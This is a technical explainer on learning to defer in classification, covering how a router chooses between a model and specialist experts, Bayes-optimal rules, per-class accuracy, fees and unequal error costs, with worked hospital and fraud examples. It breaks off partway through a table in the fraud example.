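# Learning to Defer When Experts Are Reliable Only on Some Classes: Costs, Deferral Rules and Evaluation

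## What a deferral system decides, and what it knows when it decides

In learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, a system can either answer a question itself or pass it to a person or model better placed to answer. The question is usually one of classification, i.e. which category an input such as an image or a text belongs to. The person might be a radiologist, for example, and the model is typically larger and more expensive than the one that defers. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, point to content moderation on Facebook and similar platforms, where an algorithm filters out the easily detectable material and human moderators screen the rest. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, give the example of a language model prone to making things up, which could defer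 to a more advanced or more specialised model when its answer is uncertain.

In deferral, either the model or the person answers alone, whereas a person who gets a second opinion from the model sees its suggestion before answering. People who see a model's suggestion tend to rely on it even when it is wrong, and such pairs rarely do better than the person or the model alone. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) gives this as its reason for preferring deferral.

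### One X-ray and two specialists

Suppose a hospital wants to classify chest X-rays as pneumonia, tumour or clear. It has a trained model and can call on two doctors. Doctor 1 specialises in lung infections and Doctor 2 in lung cancer, and each is much weaker on the other's cases.

The system has three parts. The *classifier* is the hospital's own model. The *experts* here are the two doctors, but in general an expert can be any person or fixed model that the system can pass an input to. The *router* decides which of them handles each input.

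The router takes an X-ray image and outputs 0, 1 or 2. If the output is 0, the classifier labels the image. If it is 1, the image goes to Doctor 1, who labels it and may also consult the patient's notes, which the model doesn't receive. If it is 2, the image goes to Doctor 2, who can do the same. In each case, the label is final. With a single expert, the router would only have to decide when to defer, but with several it must also decide to whom. In *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023) regard that choice as equally important for safe use.

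The difficulty appears as soon as one writes down how good the doctors are. These made-up figures give the share of each class that each doctor labels correctly:

| True class | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Tumour | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Clear | 0.80 | 0.80 |

An image may show a shadow that could be either disease. If it is pneumonia, Doctor 1 is almost certain to get it right and Doctor 2 is little better than chance. If it is a tumour, Doctor 2 is more reliable. The right choice of doctor therefore depends on the disease, but the router has to choose before anyone knows which disease it is. If that were already known, there would be no need to consult a doctor.

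This does the most harm when the plausible classes belong to different specialists. If the hospital split pneumonia into bacterial and viral, and Doctor 1 were good at both, the system could send Doctor 1 an image that might be either, even if it couldn't tell which.

The router also cannot simply defer whenever the classifier is unsure. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, imagine a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment, working with a doctor who is even worse at it. Deferring the uncertain cases would add errors, so the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

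### Definitions

Let X be the input and Y its true class, one of K classes. There are J experts, and M_j is the answer of expert j. Lower-case x, y and m_j are their values in a particular case.

The *class probability* η_y(x) = P(Y = y | X = x) is the chance that an input that looks like x belongs to class y. For any x, the K class probabilities add up to one. For the ambiguous X-ray, they might be 0.50 for pneumonia, 0.45 for tumour and 0.05 for clear. A system has only a model's estimates of the true probabilities.

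The *per-class accuracy* a_j(y) = P(M_j = y | Y = y) is the probability that expert j is right when the true class is y. The table above lists six of these accuracies. An expert's *domain* is the set of classes on which the expert is reliable, so tumours are in Doctor 2's domain but not in Doctor 1's.

Per-class accuracy is an average over a whole class, so it can hide large differences between inputs in that class. A doctor who scores 0.50 on tumours might catch every large one and miss every small one, so a router that could see the size of the shadow should use it. Much of the literature therefore works with P(M_j = Y | X = x), the chance that expert j is right on a particular input x. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that, unlike class probabilities, these J numbers need not add up to one, since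 several experts can be right about the same input. This difference matters later in training.

A *confusion matrix* records which mistakes an expert makes as well as how many. For Doctor 1 it might look like this, with each row adding up to one:

| True class | Answers "pneumonia" | Answers "tumour" | Answers "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Tumour | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
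| Clear | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

The diagonal entries are the per-class accuracies. They are the only entries needed under the *zero-one cost*, which is 1 for any wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The other entries matter when some mistakes are worse than others. Doctor 1 sends 15% of tumour patients home with a clear result, and a hospital may well consider that worse than diagnosing 35% with pneumonia, because those patients come back for treatment.

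### The deferral loss

Write h(x) for the classifier's answer and r(x) for the router's output, where r(x) = 0 means that the classifier answers and r(x) = j means that expert j does. The *deferral loss* is the cost that the whole system incurs on one input, whoever answers it. With the zero-one cost it is

L(h, r; x, y, m) = 1{r(x) = 0} · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + Σ_j 1{r(x) = j} · 1{m_j ≠ y},

where the sum runs over the experts j = 1, …, J, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. For any input exactly one of the J + 1 conditions on r(x) holds, so only one party's error counts.

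Suppose an X-ray shows a tumour, the classifier and Doctor 1 both answer pneumonia, and Doctor 2 answers tumour. The loss is 1 if r(x) is 0 or 1, and 0 if r(x) is 2, so the classifier's mistake doesn't add to the loss as long as the image goes to Doctor 2. This is the main difference from ordinary classification, where every mistake the model makes counts against it. Here a classifier can be very poor on some class without increasing the loss, provided the router reliably sends that class to someone who knows it.

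Experts also cost money or time, and errors differ in gravity. To allow for this, Mao and colleagues put a general cost c_j(x, y) in place of the expert's zero-one error:

L(h, r; x, y) = 1{r(x) = 0} · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + Σ_j 1{r(x) = j} · c_j(x, y).

Their analysis requires only that the costs be bounded. A natural choice is the expert's error plus a *fee* β_j, which applies whether or not the expert is right. If we know only an expert's per-class accuracy, the expected cost of deferring an input of class y is 1 − a_j(y) + β_j. With a fee of 0.05, deferring to Doctor 1 has an expected cost of 0.10 for a pneumonia and 0.55 for a tumour. Routing is difficult because the router r depends only on x, while the cost of its choice also depends on y.

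The aim is to minimise the expected deferral loss, which is the average deferral loss over all the inputs the system will meet. With zero-one costs and no fees, this means maximising the share of inputs that get a correct final answer. The best rule then compares the classifier's chance of being right on x with each expert's.

The data requirements are unusually demanding. In the standard set-up, which Verma and colleagues use, every training record holds the input, its true class and the answers of all J experts. The hospital therefore needs old X-rays that have established diagnoses and that both doctors have read. The diagnoses must also be separate from the doctors' readings. Mozannar and colleagues suggest taking the label from a consensus of three or more radiologists and the expert's answer from a single radiologist who had no part in it. Most formulations also assume that the pool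 of experts stays the same after training, as Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) note in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*. Once the system is in use, the router must decide without the labels or the experts' answers, using only x and what it learned from the records.

### Why training needs a substitute for the loss

With complete records, one can compute the deferral loss of any classifier and router by counting. Finding the pair with the lowest loss is harder. Modern models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts their parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. But the deferral loss consists of zeros and ones, so a small adjustment usually leaves it unchanged and occasionally makes it jump. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for the adjustment.

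Ordinary classification error has the same defect, but deferral is provably harder. Mozannar and colleagues studied the simplest case, with two classes, one expert, and a classifier and router that each split the inputs with a single flat boundary. Without deferral, linear programming efficiently finds a flat boundary that separates the classes perfectly if one exists. With deferral, they proved that even when a perfect classifier and router exist, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that beats the one-half error rate of coin tossing by any fixed margin, unless the complexity classes NP and RP coincide, which few theorists believe.

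The proof turns an older problem into a deferral problem. In this problem, an input is positive exactly when it lies on the correct side of two boundaries, and the expert answers "negative" to everything. If the router defers every input on the wrong side of the second boundary and the classifier applies the first boundary to the rest, the system makes no mistakes. A fast method for finding good classifier-router pairs could therefore also quickly learn the intersection of two half-spaces, a problem that earlier work had shown to be intractable. The theorem is about the worst case, and particular datasets may be much easier. The same paper gives an exact method based on mixed-integer programming, but it needs two binary variables for every training example, so it only scales to datasets of moderate size.

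Practitioners therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that stands in for the deferral loss during training. Ordinary classifiers are also trained with a surrogate, usually cross-entropy. It falls steadily as the model gives more probability to the true class, so there is always a slope to follow. Surrogates for deferral also reward the model for giving a high score to an expert who was right.

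Minimising the surrogate may not minimise the deferral loss. A surrogate is *Bayes-consistent* if minimising it over all possible functions yields the best possible deferral rule. This property is useful for screening surrogates, but it is a fairly weak guarantee because real models can represent only some functions and see only finite data. Mozannar and colleagues built a small synthetic problem that a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule can together solve without error. The earlier methods they tried, including Bayes-consistent ones, failed to find a good solution.

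### Training in one stage or two

*Single-stage training* fits the classifier and the router together so that the classifier can specialise in what the experts do badly. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with a population of two groups, where the expert is perfect on the larger group and the classifier can draw only a straight boundary. A classifier trained on its own is fitted to reduce average error over both groups, and ends up separating the classes in neither. With joint training, the classifier can ignore the larger group and fit the smaller one well, while the router tells the groups apart.

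Specialising helps the classifier because its data and capacity are limited. If it could represent any function and had unlimited data, its best answer to each input would be the most probable class, whether or not experts were available, so specialising would not help. Mozannar and Sontag therefore expect the largest benefits where data or model capacity is scarce.

*Two-stage training* takes the classifier as given and trains only the router. *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and colleagues, 2023) describes first training a predictor with a common loss such as cross-entropy, then learning a function that assigns each input to the most suitable expert. The router treats the classifier as another fixed party, so it chooses among J + 1 parties. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, considers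 this the critical case in practice because many applications already have a trained predictor. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) also argues that single-stage methods overlook practical constraints. The hospital that bought its X-ray model from a supplier and cannot retrain it has to use two-stage training, which means it cannot adapt the model to its two doctors.

### Where the problem came from

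The earliest precursor of deferral is the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer. C. K. Chow analysed it for character recognition in 1957, and Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, set out the optimum rejection rule and the relation between the error rate and the reject rate. The rule rejects an input when the probability of its most probable class falls below a threshold. Every rejection costs the same, regardless of the input or who handles it afterwards. A second line of work dealt with unequal costs among the answers. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) starts from a table of costs for each prediction and true class, and picks the prediction with the lowest expected cost. That can mean acting on the less probable class, as when a bank refuses a very large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

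Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer by replacing Chow's constant with the actual loss of the person who takes over, and showed that rejection is the special case where that loss is constant. Mozannar and Sontag then connected the two lines of work by treating "defer" as one more class alongside the K real ones, with its own cost on each example. This made deferral a cost-sensitive problem with K + 1 actions and led them to the first Bayes-consistent surrogate for more than two classes. Verma and colleagues extended this to J experts and K + J actions, and proved that an earlier multi-expert approach, Hemmer and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model, was not consistent. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) lists several later directions, including numerical prediction, experts absent from training, and sending one input to several experts at once.

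## The best deferral rule when every mistake costs the same

With the zero-one cost and no fees, a short probability calculation gives the rule with the lowest expected deferral loss. This *Bayes-optimal rule* is the target for training, but following it exactly would require the true probabilities.

### Deriving the rule

If the classifier and the router can be any functions, they can treat each input separately, so the best overall rule makes the best choice on each input x.

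For a given x the system has K + J options: it can name any of the K classes or defer to any of the J experts. Naming class k is a mistake unless Y = k, so its expected cost is 1 − η_k(x). Deferring to expert j is a mistake unless M_j = Y. Write Acc_j(x) = P(M_j = Y | X = x) for the expert's accuracy on inputs that look like x. The expected cost of deferring is then 1 − Acc_j(x), and the cheapest option is whichever has the highest chance of being right:

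h*(x) = the class y with the highest η_y(x),

r*(x) = 0 if max_y η_y(x) ≥ max_j Acc_j(x), and otherwise the expert j with the highest Acc_j(x).

If the classifier and an expert are equally likely to be correct, either may answer. Mozannar and Sontag proved the rule for one expert, and Verma and colleagues extended it to several. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) describes the one-expert version as a generalisation of Chow's rule for rejecting inputs. Rejecting an input at a fixed cost c is equivalent to deferring to an expert whose accuracy is 1 − c on every input.

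The rule uses each expert's own accuracy, not how the experts' mistakes overlap, because only one of them will answer. Adding a copy of an existing expert therefore changes nothing. As Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *When More Experts Hurt*, adding a different expert can improve the ideal rule but never make it worse, since the maximum over a larger set is never smaller. They also show that trained systems can get worse as the pool grows.

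If the classifier is fixed and imperfect, the comparison should use η_{h(x)}(x), the probability that the classifier's answer is right, which may be lower than the highest class probability. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) derives this version of the rule for one model that can pass inputs to a second. It also shows that a wrong routing decision increases the expected error in proportion to the gap between the two models' error probabilities. Wrong decisions near a tie therefore do little harm, and the router doesn't need to know every accuracy precisely.

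Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, make that last point precise for one human and one model. They consider a router that sorts inputs into groups and estimates the human's accuracy correctly on average within each group. Ties aside, the router reaches the lowest possible loss if and only if its groups separate the inputs on which the human is better than the model from the rest.

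### When accuracy depends only on the class

The router can work out Acc_j(x) without knowing the true class, by taking the expert's accuracy on each class in turn and weighting it by the probability of that class:

Acc_j(x) = Σ_y P(Y = y | X = x) · P(M_j = y | Y = y, X = x).

This is always true. Now assume that the expert's answer depends on the input only through its true class, so that a doctor is as good on one tumour as on any other. The second factor is then just the per-class accuracy, and

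Acc_j(x) = Σ_y η_y(x) a_j(y).

For the ambiguous X-ray, the class probabilities were 0.50 for pneumonia, 0.45 for tumour and 0.05 for clear. The formula gives

Doctor 1: 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.7400,

Doctor 2: 0.50 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.7425.

The classifier would be right with probability 0.50, so the image should go to a doctor. Doctor 2, the cancer specialist, is narrowly the better choice, even though pneumonia is more likely than a tumour. Doctor 1 is 40 percentage points more accurate on pneumonia, but Doctor 2 is 45 points more accurate on tumours. Pneumonia would therefore have to be more than 1.125 times as probable as a tumour to favour Doctor 1, and here it is only 1.11 times as probable.

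If someone could choose the doctor after learning the disease, accuracy on this image would be 0.9425. Not knowing the disease therefore lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, and no router that sees only x can avoid this loss.

This assumption is useful because it describes each expert with only K numbers, which can be estimated from a modest set of records. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) rely on a closely related assumption in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*: the human's answer and the model's output are independent given the true class. Their method combines the two answers instead of choosing between them, and they found that as few as ten labelled examples could be enough to fit it.

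### Ten classes and three specialists

*Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* uses simulated experts with very uneven strengths. In one set-up with ten classes, numbered 0 to 9, Expert 1 is always right on classes 0–6, Expert 2 on classes 7 and 8, and Expert 3 on class 9. On all other classes, each expert guesses uniformly at random, so it is right one time in ten.

Let q be the probability that an input belongs to a given expert's domain. That expert's accuracy on the input is then

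Acc(x) = q + (1 − q)/10.

Here are three inputs that leave the classifier in doubt:

| Class probabilities | Classifier | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 7: 0.45, class 8: 0.45, class 0: 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Class 6: 0.50, class 7: 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Class 9: 0.50, class 7: 0.30, class 0: 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The classifier is about equally unsure in all three cases, but deferral adds 46 percentage points in the first and only 5 in the others. To see why, let p be the probability of the classifier's top class, and suppose that this class lies in the expert's domain. The gain from deferring is

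(q − p) + (1 − q)/10.

The first term is the probability of the other classes in the domain. It is large when the likely classes are in the same domain, as with classes 7 and 8, and the expert can tell them apart. When the likely classes are in different domains, as with classes 6 and 7, the first term is zero. Each expert is then right if the input belongs to their domain and must guess otherwise, so deferring is hardly better than letting the classifier pick one of the two classes.

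The remaining 5 points all come from lucky guesses. With a hundred classes they would shrink to half a point, and even with ten, any fee above 0.05 would outweigh them. An expert who covered both 6 and 7 would get the second input right every time, so it matters which classes a domain groups together, as well as how many.

For Expert 3 the first term is always zero, because class 9 is the only class in the expert's domain. Whenever class 9 is the most probable, the classifier can predict it and be right as often as the expert, apart from the expert's lucky guesses on other classes. A perfect score on one class is also weak evidence of skill, since someone who answered "9" to everything would get the same score on class 9.

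Any answer from Expert 3 other than "9" proves that the class is not 9. Deferral wastes this information because it makes the expert's answer final, even when that answer is a random guess. The method of Kerrigan and colleagues would use it. Their method multiplies each class probability by the chance that the human would give the observed answer if that class were the true one, then picks the class with the highest product. On the third input, this means picking class 9 if Expert 3 says "9", and otherwise picking class 7, the more likely of the two remaining classes. The first case contributes 0.50 to the accuracy. The second contributes 0.27, the probability that the class is 7 and Expert 3 doesn't guess "9". The total is 0.77, compared with 0.55 for deferral. So combining a one-class specialist's answer with the classifier's probabilities can improve accuracy a good deal, even when deferring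 to the specialist adds almost nothing.

The choice between specialists should depend on the total probability of the classes in each one's domain, not on which single class is most probable. Suppose class 9 has probability 0.40 and classes 7 and 8 have 0.30 each. Expert 3, who specialises in class 9, would be right with probability 0.46, while Expert 2, who specialises in classes 7 and 8, would be right with probability 0.64.

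In this example, the optimal rule never needs the classifier's answer. Each class has an expert who is always right on it, so whichever class the classifier would predict, the expert on that class is at least as likely to be right. The router still uses the class probabilities to choose an expert. Letting the classifier answer is worthwhile only if the experts make mistakes within their domains or charge for their time.

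### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

If the ten classes are equally common, Expert 1 has an average accuracy of 0.73, Expert 2 of 0.28 and Expert 3 of 0.19. Someone who saw only these figures would always consult Expert 1. On the first input in the table, consulting Expert 1 would give the right answer 19% of the time instead of 91%.

An expert's average accuracy is the average of Acc_j(x) over all inputs. It is enough to choose an expert only if the same expert is the most accurate on every input, or if the router can't tell the inputs apart. It also depends on the mix of cases. If classes 7, 8 and 9 made up 80% of the inputs, Expert 1's average would fall from 0.73 to 0.28, even though its accuracy on each class would stay the same.

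Real people's accuracy varies less between classes, but small differences can still reverse a decision. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a typical human annotator by sampling from the answers that crowdworkers had given for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. This annotator was 95.2% accurate overall, but 97.8% accurate on horses and 91.0% on cats. Suppose a classifier gives a picture a 94% chance of being a cat and a 6% chance of being a dog. A system that used only the annotator's overall accuracy would defer, because 95.2% is higher than 94%. But even if the annotator never missed a dog, their expected accuracy on this picture would be 0.94 × 0.91 + 0.06 × 1 = 0.915, which is below 0.94, so the classifier should answer.

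### What per-class accuracy leaves out

The rule is optimal even if an expert's accuracy varies within a class, because deriving it requires no assumption about how experts make mistakes. If accuracy does vary, only the shortcut for calculating Acc_j(x) is wrong, because it uses the expert's average accuracy on a class instead of their accuracy on this input.

Sometimes the input shows where the expert is strong. In the earlier case, Doctor 1 catches every large tumour and misses every small one, with the other X-ray figures unchanged. If the shadow is large, Doctor 1's accuracy is 0.475 + 0.45 + 0.04 = 0.965. If it is small, it is 0.475 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.515. The shortcut puts Doctor 1's accuracy at 0.74 in both cases, so it sends both images to Doctor 2, whose accuracy is 0.7425. For the large shadow, Doctor 1 is the right choice, and sending the image to Doctor 2 lowers accuracy by about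 22 percentage points.

In some tasks the classes have almost nothing to do with expertise. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* also routes multiple-choice exam questions among three language models of different sizes. The class is the letter of the correct option, but a model's accuracy depends on how hard the question is rather than on that letter. If an expert is equally accurate on every class, the shortcut returns the same number for every input, so it can't be used to distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

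Mozannar and Sontag simulated a similar case in hate speech detection, where the expert's accuracy depended on whether a language model had classified a tweet as African-American English. In one version, the expert gave the correct label with probability 0.75 on those tweets and 0.90 on other tweets, and guessed the rest of the time. A router can detect the dialect from the text and account for this difference, which is lost in a confusion matrix because it averages over dialects.

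An expert's accuracy can also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Specificity is the accuracy on one class, the healthy cases, and a single figure for the whole day would hide this 11-point fall. The paper's optimal rule uses the expert's accuracy at time t and keeps the classifier's side the same, since the task hasn't changed. The same scan might then go to the radiologist at eight o'clock and stay with the model at eleven.

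The hardest problems concern what information the expert has. Consider an expert who sees exactly what the classifier sees and nothing else. Given x, this expert's answer can't depend on the true class in any further way, so

Acc_j(x) = Σ_y η_y(x) P(M_j = y | X = x).

If an expert sees only what the classifier sees, the expert's chance of being right is an average of the class probabilities, weighted by how often the expert gives each answer. An average can't exceed its largest value, so such an expert can match the best possible classifier but not beat it. To do better, the human needs what Nalisnick and colleagues call a richer set of features, such as a doctor's knowledge of a patient over many years.

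In the ten-class example, if the first image contains no clue that distinguishes a 7 from an 8, an expert who sees only the image can be right at most 45% of the time. The figure of 0.91 can be correct only if Expert 2 has other information, or if the image does contain a clue that the classifier missed. Real classifiers often miss such clues because they are not the best possible ones. But if people and models find the same images hard for the same reasons, the shortcut will overstate the expert's accuracy on the inputs the system is most likely to defer.

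It is unclear how far this happens with real people. Kerrigan and colleagues thought human answers and model outputs were unlikely to be exactly independent given the true class, but the dependence looked fairly weak on their two image datasets. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that this independence must fail when the human and the model see the same features, the model is the best possible one, and the human's answers are informative. In that case, merging their answers counts the same evidence twice.

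They also tested this on 28,997 human classifications of noisy photographs. They adjusted how closely a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy, then merged its output with a human answer. The version with the closest match never gave the best merged predictions. It did in a second test, on skin lesions, where the model saw only the image and a simulated human saw only the patient's age and sex and the site of the lesion. The theory predicts this result when the sources of information are separate. Both tests concern merging, so they bear on deferral only indirectly, but the shortcut relies on much the same assumption of separate information.

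Information that only the expert has makes deferral worthwhile, but it also makes routing harder. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time on one kind of X-ray. Half of the patients have an earlier scan in their notes, and a doctor is right 95% of the time for those patients and 55% of the time for the others. A router that sees only the image must use the doctor's average of 75%, so it gives every case to the classifier and the system gets 80% right. If the router could check which patients had an earlier scan, it would send those patients to the doctor and the rest to the classifier, and the system would get 87.5% right. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this kind of loss disappears only if, for each input, the hidden information never changes whether the classifier or the expert is the better choice.

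The hospital could avoid the loss in this example by giving the router an input that indicates whether an earlier scan exists. The router doesn't need the scan itself, because its existence alone determines when the doctor is better. When the doctor's advantage depends on many details of the case, the router needs more of the doctor's information. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a router with all of that information might leave the doctor with nothing to add.

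## How fees and unequal error costs change the rule

Choosing whoever is most likely to be right is the best policy only if every mistake does equal harm and consulting every expert is free. When either condition fails, the system should take the action with the lowest expected cost. Which action that is depends on what the cost includes, and papers on deferral use "cost" for several different quantities.

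### Three meanings of "cost"

Let C(y, m) be the cost of answering m when the true class is y. The cost of a correct answer, C(y, y), is usually 0. The table shows the cost to the system when expert j answers m for an input of class y.

| Convention | Cost of expert j | What one must know about the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one cost | 1{m ≠ y} | Accuracy |
| Zero-one cost plus fee | 1{m ≠ y} + β_j | Accuracy and fee |
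| Class-dependent error cost | C(y, m), plus β_j if there is a fee | How often each wrong answer occurs, and any fee |

Papers use the word "cost" differently, so two methods described as handling costs may solve different problems. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* uses "cost-sensitive" for a setting that adds a fee to the error but weights every mistake equally. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a fraud problem in which a missed fraud costs more than a false alarm and the analysts charge no fee. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), which predicts numbers instead of classes, calls the squared error the "loss" and the squared error plus the fee the "cost".

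Mozannar and Sontag use a broader definition that lets the fee vary with the input, which would be appropriate when a doctor needs longer for some scans than for others. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) also adds a penalty for using the classifier, which makes sense when running the model costs money too.

Mao and colleagues write the expert's cost in their two-stage paper as α_j · 1{m_j ≠ y} + β_j, where β_j is the fee and α_j is typically 1 or 0. With α_j = 1, the cost is error plus fee. With α_j = 0 for every expert, the cost is only the fee, so the best expert to defer to is always the one with the lowest fee, even if a specialist is far more accurate on the likely classes.

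### Choosing the cheapest action

As before, the system can treat each input separately and has K + J options. Their expected costs are

naming class k: Σ_y η_y(x) C(y, k),

deferring to expert j: β_j + Σ_y η_y(x) Σ_m P(M_j = m | Y = y, X = x) C(y, m).

The best rule is to choose the smallest of these K + J numbers. Verma and colleagues derive this rule and show that the classifier only has to be compared with the expert with the lowest cost. With zero-one costs and no fees, the rule reduces to the accuracy rule.

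Unequal error costs change the classifier's own prediction as well as which cases it defers because, as Elkan showed, the class with the lowest expected cost may not be the most probable one.

The expert's formula contains the probability of every answer m for every true class y. If the expert's answer depends on the input only through its class, these probabilities are the entries of the confusion matrix, and the rule generally requires all of them.

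The ambiguous X-ray shows why. Its class probabilities were 0.50 for pneumonia, 0.45 for tumour and 0.05 for clear. Suppose that telling a tumour patient that the lungs are clear costs 10 and any other mistake costs 1. Doctor 1 calls 35% of tumours pneumonia and 15% of them clear, so a tumour costs 0.35 × 1 + 0.15 × 10 = 1.85 on average. Doctor 1 is also wrong on 5% of pneumonias and 20% of clear scans, at a cost of 1 each. The expected cost of sending the image to Doctor 1 is

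0.50 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 1.85 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.8675.

If the classifier predicts "pneumonia", its expected cost is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50. So the classifier is now a better choice than Doctor 1, even though Doctor 1 is right on 74% of such images and the classifier on only 50%.

A colleague could have the same three accuracies as Doctor 1 but call every missed tumour pneumonia. This colleague's expected cost would be 0.025 + 0.225 + 0.010 = 0.26, less than a third of Doctor 1's, a difference that per-class accuracy cannot show.

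Accuracy can still be enough to decide some cases, because it puts bounds on the expected cost. Doctor 2 misses 5% of tumours. If all of those misses are labelled "pneumonia", the expected cost of Doctor 2 on this image is 0.2575, and if all are labelled "clear", it is 0.46. Both are below the classifier's 0.50, so Doctor 2 is the better choice whatever the rest of the confusion matrix contains.

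The full matrix is much harder to estimate. With ten classes, each expert has 90 separate error rates instead of 10 accuracies, and the most serious mistakes may be rare. In a record of 20 tumours, Doctor 1 would call about three of them clear, so an estimate of the error rate that determines the decision in the case above would be imprecise.

An expert's per-class accuracies are enough in two cases. The first is when the cost of a mistake depends only on the true class. If every error on class y costs w_y, the expert's expected error cost is Σ_y η_y(x) w_y (1 − a_j(y)). The second is when there are only two classes, because each class then has only one possible wrong answer.

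### What a fee does

With zero-one costs and a fee, deferring to expert j costs 1 − Acc_j(x) + β_j. The system should therefore pick the expert with the highest Acc_j(x) − β_j and defer only if that value exceeds the classifier's chance of being right. For one expert, Liu and colleagues state this as a requirement that the expert's accuracy exceed the classifier's by at least the fee. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) applies the same margin to an already fixed classifier, using the loss that classifier actually incurs.

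Fees also change the choice between experts. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* sets each expert's fee to the share of classes it covers. In the ten-class example, Expert 1 (classes 0–6) has a fee of 0.7 and Expert 3 (class 9) has a fee of 0.1. Each is always right on the classes it covers and wrong 90% of the time on the others.

Take an input that is certain to belong to one of these two domains, and let q be the probability that it belongs to Expert 1's. The expected costs are

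Expert 1: 0.9(1 − q) + 0.7 = 1.6 − 0.9q,

Expert 3: 0.9q + 0.1.

Without the fees, Expert 1 is cheaper when 0.9(1 − q) < 0.9q, or q > 0.5. With the fees, it is cheaper when 1.6 − 0.9q < 0.9q + 0.1, which simplifies to 1.5 < 1.8q, or q > 0.833.

At q = 0.8 the system therefore picks Expert 3, who is right 28% of the time, over Expert 1, who is right 82% of the time. It gives up 54 percentage points of accuracy to save 0.6 in fees. This is the correct decision if the fees are real prices. In a hospital, it would more likely mean that someone had set the fees too high relative to the cost of a mistake.

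The two fees affect this boundary, 0.5 + (0.7 − 0.1)/1.8, only through their difference, so raising both by the same amount wouldn't move it. The level of the fees would matter if a classifier could answer for free, but these experiments didn't include that option.

If the system had such a classifier, with correct class probabilities, it could name class 9 itself at an expected cost of 1 − η_9(x). Asking Expert 3 would cost 1 − 0.9η_9(x), which is never less. Expert 1 would cost at least 0.7, so the classifier would answer whenever its top class had a probability of 0.3 or more. Most of the experts would then go unused, although the system uses all of them in the experiments with the same fees.

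The highest fee worth paying depends on how much an expert can save. With zero-one costs the saving is at most 1, so a fee of 1 or more ends deferral. Other error measures allow much higher fees. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) uses squared error and varies the fee on the Jena dataset. Never deferring cost 4.183 on average. Always deferring at a fee of 6.4 cost 8.898, of which about 2.50 came from the experts' errors, so consulting an expert saved about 1.69 on average before the fee. At a fee of 0.8, the router consulted an expert in 60.6% of rounds and reduced the average cost to 3.078. At a fee of 6.4, its cost was the same as never deferring.

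Fees can change the deferral rule abruptly. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, a language model passes some questions to a queue for human experts. Raising the penalty for keeping questions waiting lowered accuracy from 91.27% to 81.06%. When the fee for expert review was 3 or higher, the system stopped deferring completely, and accuracy fell to the language model's own 67.83%.

### When a missed fraud costs more than a false alarm

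A hypothetical bank can let its model clear or flag a transaction, or it can pass the transaction to one of two analysts. Analyst A catches 95% of frauds but wrongly flags 30% of honest transactions. Analyst B catches only 60% of frauds but wrongly flags just 2% of honest transactions. Neither analyst charges a fee.

Let p be the probability that a transaction is fraudulent. A false alarm costs 1 and a missed fraud costs c. The four options have these expected costs:

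Model clears: cp

Analyst B: 0.40cp + 0.02(1 − p)

Analyst A: 0.05cp + 0.30(1 − p)

Model flags: 1 − p

Dividing all four by 1 − p doesn't change their order. With t = cp/(1 − p), they become t, 0.02 + 0.40t, 0.30 + 0.05t and 1. Each option is the cheapest over one range of t, and the boundaries lie where neighbouring options cost the same:

- Model clears and B: t = 0.02 + 0.40t, so t = 0.02/0.60 = 1/30.
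- B and A: 0.02 + 0.40t = 0.30 + 0.05t, so t = 0.28/0.35 = 0.8.
- A and model flags: 0.30 + 0.05t = 1, so t = 0.70/0.05 = 14.

To turn these into probabilities, solve t = cp/(1 − p) for p, which gives p = t/(c + t).

| Boundary | Equal costs (c = 1) | Missed fraud costs ten times as much (c = 10) |
|---|---|---|
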